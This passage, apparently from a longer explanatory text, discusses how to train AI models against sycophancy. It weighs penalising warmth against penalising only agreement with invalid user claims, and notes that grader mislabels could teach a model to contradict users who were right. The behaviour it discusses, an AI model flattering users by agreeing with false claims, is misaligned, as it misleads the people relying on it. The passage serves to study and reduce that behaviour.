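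Fixed penalties on warmth would have a similar drawback, because penalising every validating sentence would remove reassurance that people need along with the flattery. A developer could instead follow Bhattacharjee and colleagues in labelling whether each of the user's claims is valid, and penalise only agreement with invalid claims. The model could then still be kind while correcting a mistake. But the AI grader that supplies these labels makes some mistakes, and marking valid claims as invalid would teach the model to argue with users who were right.
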